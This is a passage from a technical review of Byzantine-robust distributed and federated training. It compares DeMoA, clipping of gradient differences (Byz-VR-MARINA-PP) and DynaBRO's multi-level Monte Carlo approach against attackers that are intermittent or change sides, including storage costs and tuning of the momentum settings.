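On CIFAR-10, each client took part with probability 0.1. The number of participants then varies from round to round, and attackers outnumber honest clients in 7.4% of rounds. Training with both baselines collapsed after such a round in the first epoch. DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, averaged over three seeds.

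The MNIST comparison is weaker evidence because most runs with its settings would not fail as early as the baselines did. At p = 0.5, attackers outnumber honest clients in only about one round in 2,200, so three epochs of 30 rounds have a 4% chance of including such a round. The baseline runs nevertheless included one by epoch 3, and their plotted curves end there.

Some rules did poorly even with DeMoA. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* attributes this to a Byzantine share larger than those rules tolerate. The paper reports a momentum setting of α = 0.9 and defines α as the weight of the new gradient, while most libraries use 0.9 for the weight of the old average. Anyone repeating the tests should check which definition the code uses.

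None of the attacks was designed to exploit the stored vectors. At p = 0.1, the server keeps a Byzantine client's vector for about ten rounds, until that client next participates. The server shortens the vector each round but keeps its direction, so one message becomes a small time-coupled attack. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* leaves attacks on the stored vectors to future work.

The method suits tens or hundreds of clients better than millions. One vector of a million parameters takes 4 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million clients would take 4 terabytes, and each client would take part so rarely that its stored vector would be long out of date. The server must also see each client's vector, which standard secure aggregation prevents. If clients send plain gradients, the server can spare them some work by computing all the averages itself, and it will still have a phone's average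 if the phone loses its local data.

### Clipping gradient differences

The thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* covers a different approach, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. It is designed for training in which attackers will sometimes hold the majority in a round, and it limits what they can do when that happens.

The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds, each selected client computes the gradient at the new and previous parameters and sends only the difference. The server clips each difference to a length of at most λ times that of the last model step, combines the clipped differences with a robust rule, and adds the result to g.

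If the loss has smoothness constant L, its true gradient changes by at most L times the length of the step. Clipping therefore leaves the honest differences unchanged when gradients are exact and λ is at least as large as every client's smoothness constant. After a step of length η‖g‖, even a sample made up entirely of attackers can change g by at most λη‖g‖. With λ = 2 and η = 0.1, that is 20% of the estimate's length, so the attackers cannot return the model to its starting point in one step.

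Errors from several bad rounds can still add up, so the server occasionally computes a new estimate from full gradients. Those rounds have no small difference to clip, so the server needs enough clients to guarantee an honest majority. With at most 5 attackers, 11 clients are enough.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* objects that full gradients or very large batches are inefficient in deep learning. The thesis also contains an analysis without full-batch gradients. The experiments on DeMoA used another version, which clips differences between momentum vectors and has no convergence proof. This version stayed stable when clients had identical data but reached lower accuracy than DeMoA. When clients had different data, its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs failed. Without attackers it had the worst accuracy of the four methods, although its clipping radius had been tuned over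 three values. These results are a reason for caution about the momentum version but provide little evidence about the method with the proof.

An operator that draws small samples from a large population of clients may still prefer clipping differences, because the server doesn't need to store a vector for each client. When there are a few dozen clients that return regularly, DeMoA is easier to add to existing worker momentum.

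### Clients that change sides

Partial participation changes which attackers' updates reach the server. The problem is harder when the same machine is honest in one round and Byzantine in the next, because of an intermittent fault, a software update or an attacker who moves between machines. The 2021 paper notes that no algorithm can converge if attackers can swap places with honest workers in every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* studies what is possible when such changes are less frequent.

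A long momentum memory is a liability when the attacker can change which workers it controls. Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 25 workers, moves to another five every 50 rounds, and leaves the previous five with stored averages that are 100 times the clipping radius away from the centre. At β = 0.99, each of those averages takes about 460 rounds to come back within the radius, even though the worker is honest again. After the fourth move, all 25 workers send bad vectors, although the attacker never controls more than five at once. At β = 0.9, recovery takes 44 rounds, so at most ten workers are affected at once.

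The worker momentum setting in the convergence theorem makes this worse because it lengthens the memory to the order of √T rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a memory of 100 rounds, 100 well-spaced changes could affect every round. With a memory of 20 rounds, they would affect at most 2,000.

Very large batches would remove the noise without any memory between updates, but they would have to grow in proportion to T. For 10,000 rounds, each worker would compute on the order of 100 million gradients. DynaBRO, the method in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, gets nearly the same accuracy from a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo, in which most batches are small and a few are very large:

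1. The server draws a whole number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker sends average gradients at the current x for batches of size 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J.
3. The server applies its robust rule separately to each batch size, which gives the aggregates u₀, u_(J−1) and u_J.
4. It moves the model along u₀ + 2^J·(u_J − u_(J−1)), or along u₀ alone if 2^J is larger than T.

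The value J has probability 1/2^J, which cancels the factor 2^J in the expected value. This leaves the sum u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + …, in which everything cancels except the aggregate for the largest batch. When T is 10,000, the server's estimate therefore has the small bias of a batch of 8,192, while each worker computes only about 20 gradients per update on average. The drawback is a higher variance, which grows with log T.

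With fixed attackers and identical data, this method matches the rate of worker momentum up to a factor of √(log T), where T is the number of training rounds. If attackers change sides, it keeps nearly the same rate as long as the number of rounds with a change is at most of order √T, or about 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of rounds with a change.

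A change in the middle of a large batch is especially dangerous because the server multiplies the difference between two aggregates by 2^J, which would enlarge an error 1,024 times at J = 10. DynaBRO therefore adds a filter against such errors. Its proof for changing attackers assumes that the noise has a hard limit, instead of just a limited variance, and that all workers have the same data. With an adaptive learning rate, the operator does not need to know δ or L.

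The occasional large batches are awkward in practice. In 10,000 updates, about one requires every worker to compute batches of 4,096 and 8,192 gradients, and the server has to wait for the slowest worker. This is more realistic in a cluster than on phones.

Operators who expect only occasional changes can keep worker momentum if they use β = 0.9 and reset a worker's average whenever the machine returns from a failure, a reinstallation or a suspected attack. They are safer if they also keep the averages on the server and limit the length of each gradient before adding it, because an attacker can then no longer overwrite an average in one round. At β = 0.99, an attacker who controlled a worker for 50 rounds would replace only about 40% of its average, and only with gradients of limited length.
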